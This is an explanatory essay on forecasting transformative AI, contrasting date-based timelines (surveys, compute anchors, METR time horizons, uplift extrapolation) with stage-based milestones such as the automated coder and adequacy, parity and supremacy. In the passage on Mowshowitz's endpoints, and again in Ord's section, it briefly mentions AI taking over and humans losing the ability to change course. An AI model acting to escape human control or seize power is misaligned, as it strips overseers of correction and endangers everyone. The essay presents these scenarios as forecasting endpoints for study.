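# Timing and stage framings of how transformative AI will unfold

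## What it means to forecast AI by dates or by stages

People usually forecast advanced artificial intelligence in one of two ways. Forecasters who use a timing framing predict the year when AI will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Those who use a stage framing predict the sequence of steps that AI development will pass through on the way, and how much time will separate them. The same beliefs can usually be expressed in either framing, but each leaves something out.

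A hypothetical forecaster expects AI to take over computer programming in 2027 and AI research in 2029, to match people at most other desk work in 2030, and to run most farms, factories and building sites by about 2040. She can summarize this forecast with a date, as "AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2030", or as a sequence of stages, as "AI automates coding first, then AI research, then the physical economy".

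A forecast of "AGI by 2030" gives people a rough idea of how long they have. A student can compare the date with the length of a degree, and a minister can compare it with the next election. On January 1, 2031, everyone can check whether the forecast was right, provided they agreed beforehand on what would count as AGI. But they can't tell from the date what 2029 will look like. Life might go on much as before until AGI arrives, or most programmers might have been out of work for two years by then. They also can't tell what 2031 will look like, since robot-run factories might follow AGI within a year or take forty.

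Someone who knows only the order of the stages still knows what to watch for. If AI has taken over coding but people still direct the research, they can tell which stage they are in, and they know that programmers have reason to worry before electricians do. But the sequence might start next year or in 2070, and nobody can plan around that. An order without dates is also hard to refute, because only an event out of order would contradict it, and there may be no such event to check while little is happening.

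The contrast between dates and stages is a way of sorting work that people did for other reasons, and no single text founded it. Most forecasters use both framings at once rather than belonging to a school of dates or a school of stages. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) names two milestones in a fixed order, AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers and then AI that can automate all white-collar work, and puts probabilities on the date of each.

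### The basic terms

A *milestone* is a defined event or threshold that can be dated, such as a leading lab's first release of a model whose code no human wrote. A *stage* is the period between two milestones, during which a stated condition holds, such as AI writing the code while people still choose the experiments. A *gap* is the time between successive milestones. In the invented forecast, the gap between coding and AI research is two years. A forecaster who has the order of the milestones, the gaps and one date can calculate the other dates.

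A *timeline* is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. Careful forecasters state it as a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2033, and 90% by 2060. Someone who says only "AGI by 2030" might be nearly certain, or might think it slightly more likely than not.

*Transformative AI*, one of the two most common milestones, is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He meant it to cover more than AGI or superintelligence. A system that could design drugs and materials but not book a train ticket would qualify if the drugs and materials changed the world enough.

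*AGI* is AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive work, so that an employer could put it into almost any desk job. This is one of many definitions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sets a higher bar, "generally smarter than humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with a score from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

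Definitions of AGI differ enough to make a forecast ambiguous. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) reports that AI met some older definitions several years ago but, by others, still lacks essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, reserves the term for a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. Also in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had come, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. A person who predicts "AGI by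 2030" could therefore mean something that happened in 2023, something that happened in September 2026, or something still to come.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Three months would be a fast takeoff and fifteen years a slow one. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. For example, a model might find a more efficient way to train models, the lab would use that method to train a successor, and the successor would find the next improvement sooner.

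*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life once it exists. An AI might be able to keep a company's books in 2028 but be doing so at only a third of companies in 2035, because auditors, insurers and habit slow its adoption. Because of diffusion, an ability can arrive years before its effects.

### Date and order can vary separately

Two people can agree on the date when transformative AI will arrive and still disagree about what will happen before then. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) sketches several paths, two of which illustrate this. In one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, so superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. In another, AI first drives growth across many industries, puts large numbers of people out of work and speeds up research of all kinds, and self-improvement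 begins in earnest only later. Either path is compatible with "AGI in 2030", but people who expected different paths would want quite different preparations. Forethought considers understanding the early changes at least as useful for deciding what to do as understanding timelines, though the essay supports this view with argument rather than measurement.

People can also agree on a date and disagree about what follows. Ajeya Cotra illustrates this in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* by fixing the date. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year.

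On the fast view, AI improving AI produces a vastly superhuman system within months, and that system needs only days to months to develop technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines that build chips and factories, so the same change takes some years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect research to go modestly faster or merely to avoid slowing down. People with any of these views can give the same forecast date, such as 2028. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by physical technology because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are both so vague.

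Forecasters can also change their dates while keeping the stages in the same order, as the AI Futures Project's record shows. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By April the forecasts were moving earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding at a leading lab moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would probably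 arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Over nine months the dates moved by a year or more, while the expected order of automation remained coding, then AI research, then nearly all other desk work.

The date and the gap are logically independent, but in practice they may well be correlated, and a forecaster who learns something about one should probably adjust the other. Cotra notes in a footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect to wait longer for the milestone that starts it. Presumably the same bottlenecks would slow progress before and after that milestone. There is also an argument for the opposite link. If AGI comes early, there may be less spare computing power for it to use, which would slow the passage to superintelligence.

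Some of the apparent pattern is only a difference in how people define AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately mean a milder kind of AGI. Takeoff looks longer when it is measured from a milder milestone, even if the speaker expects the same events on the same days as someone with a stricter definition.

### "When" needs an "until what"

Zach Stein-Perlman's forum post *Operationalizing timelines* criticizes nearly all the usual endpoints for AI forecasts. It calls AGI too vague, and argues that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would come after the events worth watching for. With transformative AI, it can be unclear which year's systems qualify. Suppose the AI of 2025 would need ten years to bring about a new industrial revolution if all progress stopped there, and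 the AI of 2026 would need one. The 2026 systems would then cause the transition, though the 2025 systems were already capable of it. Whether a system qualifies also depends on facts about the world as well as on the AI, which is odd for a measure of AI.

Stein-Perlman took this to suggest that dating one threshold may be the wrong exercise. He quoted Michael Aird, who thought it might be more useful, for at least some purposes, to know when various capabilities short of transformative AI would arrive, in what order and how far apart. For example, someone who protects hospitals from hackers needs to know when AI will be able to find flaws in their software, and whether AI that can repair those flaws will come before or after. They can't learn either from the date of transformative AI. The post doesn't work through a case, and Stein-Perlman said openly that he had no answers, so his suggestion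 is better treated as a good question than as a result.

He also said a survey of timelines should specify whether the forecast assumes no catastrophe happens first, whether it concerns the year something becomes feasible or the year it happens, and whether it allows for people deliberately slowing AI down. Any of these could change an answer even if the milestone stays the same.

In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defends vague endpoints by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the cloud and bring ropes for the poor visibility, even though the haze thickens gradually and they will not agree on the minute they entered it. When a reader pressed him for something measurable, Ord answered that precise milestones have their own drawback. A forecast of when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, for example, depends on the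 last few jobs, some of which may stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility. That has little to do with his main concern, how long people have left to influence the outcome. Ord's defence seems right for anyone planning from a distance. It helps less in late 2026, when the ambiguous period has plainly begun and company heads announce AGI while researchers deny it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a more practical line in November 2026, when many forecasters were bringing their dates forward at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, set out what a timeline might be counting down to:

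- an AI system with some particular capability
- some impact in the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can in practice no longer change the outcome
- AI running AI research, with humans functionally out of the loop
- a visible takeover, with AI clearly in charge
- the death of every human being

He thinks there are good reasons to care about all six. They can happen on different dates and need not follow the order listed. The invented forecaster's "AGI by 2030" gives a date for a capability but not for the other five. Impact on the physical world may come only after diffusion. The point of no return might come before most people notice any impact, or it might never come.

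Some items on the list also don't happen at a single moment. Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement has no exact start, and that people's ability to change course would probably fade gradually. He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which each has clearly happened, much as Ord does with his cloud. Only the last item, death, has no such ambiguity for him.

The choice of endpoint can change a forecast by years. The essay *Timelines to what?* proposes forecasting when the most important decisions about AI will be made, instead of when AI will reach some capability. Its rough numbers come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts even odds on the full automation of AI research by March 2031. He also estimates that about 40% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2033, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. The halfway point of that importance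 therefore falls between 2033 and 2036, roughly two to five years after his median date for automated research.

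## How forecasts of dates are made and what they depend on

A timeline can be expressed as a curve F(t), the probability that a milestone has arrived by time t. F starts near 0, never falls, and levels off at 1, or below 1 if the forecast allows that the milestone may never arrive. The median is the date at which F reaches 0.5. An 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 0.1 to the date at which it reaches 0.9. The mode, or most likely year, is the year in which F rises most, and it can come well before the median.

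*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, gives three such curves for the *automated coder*, meaning AI so useful for coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's curve reaches 10% in January 2027, 50% in November 2027 and 90% in April 2030. Eli Lifland's reaches the same levels in June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The gap between the two curves grows from five months at the 10% level to about forty years at the 90% level. Both curves assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by government intervention would not prove either forecast wrong.

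If the milestone has not arrived by date a, the curve also gives the chance that it arrives by a later date b, which is (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)). Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* uses an earlier curve of Kokotajlo's for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That curve gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. If the current term ends without it, the chance for the next term rises to 0.35/0.72, or about 49%, even if Kokotajlo has learned nothing else.

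Nobody can observe F directly, so forecasters estimate it by asking people or by extending a trend. The trend methods also rely a good deal on asking people.

### Expert surveys

The most recent expert survey on when AGI will arrive is the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The median forecast from its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether a forecast of "AGI 2027" can be scored. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

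The effects of question wording are easier to see in an older and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, and a journal published the study in 2025. The respondents, 15% of those invited, had all published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves.

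Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging both require judgment calls. Suppose 51 people are sure that AGI will come by 2030 and 49 are sure that it will come in 2100. The averaged curve stays at 51% from 2030 until 2100, and its median is 2030. If two of the 51 switch to 2100, the median jumps to 2100. Real answers are more spread out, but a median can still hide a divided group.

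Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. When they asked other respondents when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, the median was 2116.

The two answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69 years between the dates. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have dated the adoption of the machines, although the instructions for both questions were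 to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, contains this misreading: it describes the 2116 date for occupations as requiring economic deployment.

A second effect came from the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how probable the milestone was by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half in which years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. Respondents were assigned to the versions at random, so the form of the question probably caused the difference. Perhaps people who see a list of years that runs to 50 assume that a distant date is a normal answer. Nobody knows which version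 is more accurate, and the published estimate of 2047 gives them equal weight.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves because the wording stays nearly the same. The median date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then thirteen years earlier, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. Even respondents given the question wording that tends to produce later dates predicted a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined sample had in 2022.

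### Crowd forecasts

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, volunteers enter probability curves, which they can revise at any time, and the site combines them. According to a chart that Ord reproduces, the crowd's average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period.

A well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because someone who expects to move it earlier next year should do so now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore unexpected. It could mean that the crowd reacted too slowly, or that there were several real surprises in a row. Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from the fact that the dates from surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved earlier. They also warn that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody's calibration can be checked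 against them. The methods are also less independent than they look, because the forecasters read one another's work.

AI systems now make forecasts too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional Metaculus forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI already equals or beats the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this skill carries over to other kinds. A question such as "when will AGI arrive?" may not be resolved for decades, and success on short-range questions is limited evidence of skill at answering it.

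### Estimates from computing power

Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors*, written for what is now Coefficient Giving, was for several years the standard attempt to calculate a date. Cotra first used comparisons from biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10^24 operations, and the highest was all the computation done by nervous systems throughout evolution, roughly 10^41. Cotra weighted these and several intermediate anchors, then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The median forecast was around 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 two years later.

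Such a model divides the remaining gap in computation by the rate at which the gap closes. If training needs 10^R operations, developers can afford the equivalent of 10^N today, and N grows by g each year, the wait is (R − N)/g years. A gap of six powers of ten takes twelve years to close at half a power per year, and six years at twice that rate. The biological comparisons left R uncertain by up to seventeen powers of ten, so the forecast depended heavily on how they were weighted. Still, the report made people who disagreed about the date say which number they disputed. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten had suspected that forecasters gave early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but later decided that the bias had run the other way.

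### Extending a trend in ability

More recent forecasters mostly extrapolate from measurements of what AI can do, rather than from comparisons with biology. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on software tasks and runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. Its 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds in 80% of them.

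To get a date from this trend, a forecaster needs the present horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon at which the milestone counts as reached. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, it is 9.4 doublings away. Those doublings would take about 38 months at four months each, which gives mid-2029, or about 52 months at 5.5 months each, which gives summer 2030.

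The AI Futures Project made adjustments of this kind in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of new data. He also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months. He made this second change because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, not because he had measured what replacing programmers requires.

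Lifland and colleagues name two weaknesses. One is the target, because they are not sure what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The other is the shape of the trend. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 9.4 doublings take 25 months instead of 38, and the date moves to May 2028. Infinitely many doublings would then take 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by August 2029. People strongly disagree about how much the trend should steepen, so their dates differ.

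### The uplift extrapolation

Lifland and colleagues therefore prefer another measure, *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work, here coding at a leading lab. With an uplift of 1, AI makes no difference. They assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now U, the excess doubles every D months and the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of A, the wait is

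D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median guesses are U = 2, D = 5 and A = 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Changing one guess at a time moves the date as follows.

| Guesses | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
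| Automated coder at 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

The forecast depends far more on present uplift than on the target, because growth starts from the excess over 1, which is only 0.04 for an uplift of 1.04. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, adds less than one doubling. The group uses 20x because the full model ignores the possibility that AI completes coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

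Present uplift is also hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing these and other estimates.

The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, implying a doubling time of about two months. But the later figure concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they exaggerate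 the excess by the same proportion each time. A bigger worry is that the two figures are different kinds of average, and the earlier one came from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, so part of the rise may come from these differences.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project post raised the more basic objection that AI could make programmers twenty times faster and still produce nothing without them, if every project needs a person at some step. The objection seems right about the simple formula, which uses a measure of how much AI helps programmers to forecast their replacement. A very high uplift is still some evidence that AI can work independently, because a programmer who has to do even a tenth of the old work by hand can't become more than ten times faster.

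Lifland and colleagues also tried extrapolating from the revenue of the leading AI company. This gave dates similar to those from uplift and time horizons, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves limited weight because the same three people guessed the inputs to all three methods, and they concede that they may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views. By November, Lifland and colleagues had moved their dates earlier again because of new evidence.

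### How recent forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts were more accurate but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

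Todd and other forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress by wide margins. As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists expected, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year before that date. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

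The largest error concerned unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-class problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a score can seem flat shortly before it climbs steeply.

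Forecasts of effects on the world were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may even have been too high. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. By August 2026, events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. It predicted that the automated coder would arrive at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027.

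These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the slower trend of the early 2020s. They are weaker evidence about AGI itself, because nobody has yet scored a forecast of AGI against an agreed definition, and the misses on mathematics and coding partly share one cause, so they are not fully independent. They are still relevant to the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050, because most of the panel had recently underestimated progress on the abilities that were easiest to measure.

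### One date or a wide spread

Todd could do this scoring only because people had written down numbers and dates. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-class problem by December 2027. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the September 2026 solution holds up, Todd's penalty is 0.93², or about 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25. Someone who had said only that AI would "eventually" do important mathematics would get no penalty, but would have given readers no useful information about when.

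People also cannot check a forecast that gives a date for an event without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions, and for the previous year it counted two of ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last prediction in the 2026 edition is simply "AGI 2027". Lee notes that the report does not define AGI, which leaves no standard for grading the prediction. LEAP's definition is debatable, but people could at least check whether it had been met.

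Ord accepts that forecasting dates is worthwhile but objects to reducing a forecast to one number. When he wrote *Broad timelines*, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI on a par with top experts had its mode in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A minister who hears "four years" will probably take it to mean three to five. This kind of misreading was such a problem for *AI 2027* that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Ord expects critics to treat the whole field as discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully.

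Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution over dates. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree, and someone with a narrow forecast has to assume most of them are wrong. His median is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

Because the arrival date of transformative AI is so uncertain, planning means preparing for both early and late arrival. Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance of an eruption next year because the volcano will probably stay quiet. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since that may not happen until it is too late to do much. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative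 AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Work that has an effect sooner has a separate advantage, because fewer people are working on AI safety now than probably will be later. Ord thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, while specialists in AI risk may neglect the chance of late arrival.

The argument from disagreement is weaker if some of the people disagreeing have better records than others. Todd's scoring is some reason to give less weight to forecasters who expected slow progress, which should shift the distribution earlier and perhaps narrow it. It is hard to say by how much, because 18 months of benchmark results are weak evidence against delays of decades. Lifland has one of the better records, and in his August forecast he still gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070.

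## How stages are defined and what puts them in order

A stage-based forecast needs a test for each milestone, so that people can tell when one stage ends and the next begins. It also needs a reason to expect the milestones in a particular order. Forecasters have based their tests on how capable AI is, whose work it could take over, and how widely it has spread.

The reasons for expecting an order vary in strength. An order is *logical* if reaching the later milestone entails having reached the earlier one, as finishing a marathon in under three hours entails finishing one in under four. An order is *causal* if reaching one milestone helps bring about the next, as cheap steel helped bring about skyscrapers. A causal order can fail if the first milestone doesn't help enough or if people reach the next one another way. An order is merely *observed* if events have followed it so far but nobody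 has shown that they had to. Most babies crawl before they walk, for example, but some walk without ever crawling.

When stages are in logical order, reaching the later one entails having reached the earlier one, so the order can't be reversed. The gap between them may be any length, including zero. For example, a strong runner can beat both a slower and a faster target time in a first marathon.

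### Ladders of ability

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a ladder of five levels:

1. *Chatbots* can hold a conversation.
2. *Reasoners* can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools.
3. *Agents* can spend several days acting for a user.
4. *Innovators* can help to invent things.
5. *Organizations* can do the work of a whole organization.

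These descriptions set no thresholds, so people can argue about whether AI has reached a level, especially level 4. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, written when GPT-4 was new, warns that a fluke or a stunt can satisfy any milestone that requires AI to do something only once. For example, a program called Racter wrote a published book in 1984, but people took an interest only because a computer had written it. Several inventions in different fields that experts would value regardless of who made them would be better evidence that AI had reached level 4.

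Few of these levels have to arrive in a set order. A theorem prover can solve hard problems without being able to chat. A robot vacuum cleaner acts on its own but reasons very little. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed, so AI arguably met the description of level 4 before most people had used a level 1 system.

Level 5 comes closest to requiring the levels below it, because almost any organization has to talk to people, solve problems and act. But a parcel company can go for years without inventing anything, so AI could run one without reaching level 4. AI can also excel at short tasks and still be bad at running a business. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence noted that AI agents beat human experts at one-off tasks, but the best model could not yet keep a vending machine profitable.

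The ladder mostly follows the history of language models. Developers trained models to converse and then to reason, and then gave them tools and longer tasks. Each step probably helped with the next, so the order is causal within this line of research. A different kind of AI might reach the stages in a different order.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2024 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI by how well it performs compared with people. *Emerging* AI performs about as well as an unskilled person. *Competent* AI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, *expert* AI as well as the top 10%, *virtuoso* AI as well as the top 1%, and *superhuman* AI better than everyone. Examiners could determine a grade by giving AI and a sample of skilled adults the same tasks, though they would first have to agree on the tasks.

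For any fixed set of tasks, these grades have a logical order, since whatever beats 99% of people also beats 90%. The paper also separates narrow AI from general AI, but no such order holds between them. Chess programs were superhuman long before any general system was even competent. Sarma and colleagues mention a further scale for how independently AI acts, which depends partly on what people choose to allow. A hospital might let an expert-level system only advise its doctors, while a trading firm lets a much weaker system act alone.

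### Tests of replacement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls its first milestone the automated coder. An AI reaches it if a lab using only that AI for coding would progress as fast as it would using only its human coders. The AI may use only 5% of the lab's computing power.

The test involves imagining this AI dropped into the present day, so the definition of each job stays fixed. Second Thoughts points out that a job changes as AI takes over parts of it, until people are left with whatever AI can't do. If "coding" always meant whatever programmers were doing at the time, AI might never replace them, however much of their old work it did.

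The later milestones require more than coding:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of a lab's AI research without people. This takes *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, at the level of the best human researcher.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above a lab's best human researcher as that person is above the lab's median researcher.
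- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An AI that does all of a lab's research must also do its coding, so a superhuman AI researcher can't arrive before an automated coder. But AI could develop better research taste than any person, meaning it chooses experiments better, while still needing people to write the code. It would then reach both milestones at once, when its coding caught up.

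Top-expert-dominating AI should likewise be able to do a lab's coding and research, because both are cognitive tasks. It might not if coding or research is among the few exceptions allowed by the definition's "virtually all", or if the AI costs too much to run in place of a lab's staff. Either a superintelligent AI researcher or a top-expert-dominating AI could come first, because the former requires extreme skill in a single field and the latter requires breadth.

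A lab is unlikely to dismiss its programmers to test whether it has an automated coder, so the evidence will be indirect. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that a lab's own employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had fully automated their research, while other kinds of automation could be messier to judge. Test scores are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks, but Epoch AI observes that AI's economic effects remained muted.

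Forecasters can also replace named milestones with a percentage. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the median forecast is that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. Using a percentage avoids arguments about where a stage begins, but, like uplift, the percentage can be very high while the work still requires people.

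### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the dependence of production on people. Farms have far more machines than they did in the year 1000, but if nobody could do farm work tomorrow, the machines would stand idle and people would starve. Removing people from farming would therefore still cut output by 100%, while removing the machines would probably cut it by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

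A sector reaches *adequacy* when the AI would still produce some output if the people were removed. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person who teams up with a chess computer can at best defer to it on every move, and so adds only cost.

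The following invented figures are for a sector that produces 100 units when people and AI work together.

| | Output of AI alone | Output of people alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 | 100% | 40% |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 | 95% | 50% |
| Parity | 40 | 30 | 60% | 70% |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 | −10% | 90% |

Within one sector, these milestones have a logical order. Let H be the share of output that would be lost without people, and A the share that would be lost without AI. Adequacy means that some output would remain without people (H < 100%), parity means that losing AI would reduce output more than losing people would (A > H), and supremacy means that output would rise without people (H < 0). Parity implies adequacy because output can't fall below zero, so A is at most 100%, and any H smaller than A must be below 100%.

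Supremacy also implies parity, assuming firms don't keep using AI that lowers their output. If H is negative, A is greater than H unless removing the AI would raise output by at least as much as removing the people. That could happen only if people and AI interfered with each other so badly that each did better alone, and a firm in that position would stop using AI.

Because of this logical order, parity can't be more likely than adequacy by any given date. A forecast that gives parity a 40% chance by 2030 and adequacy a 30% chance is inconsistent.

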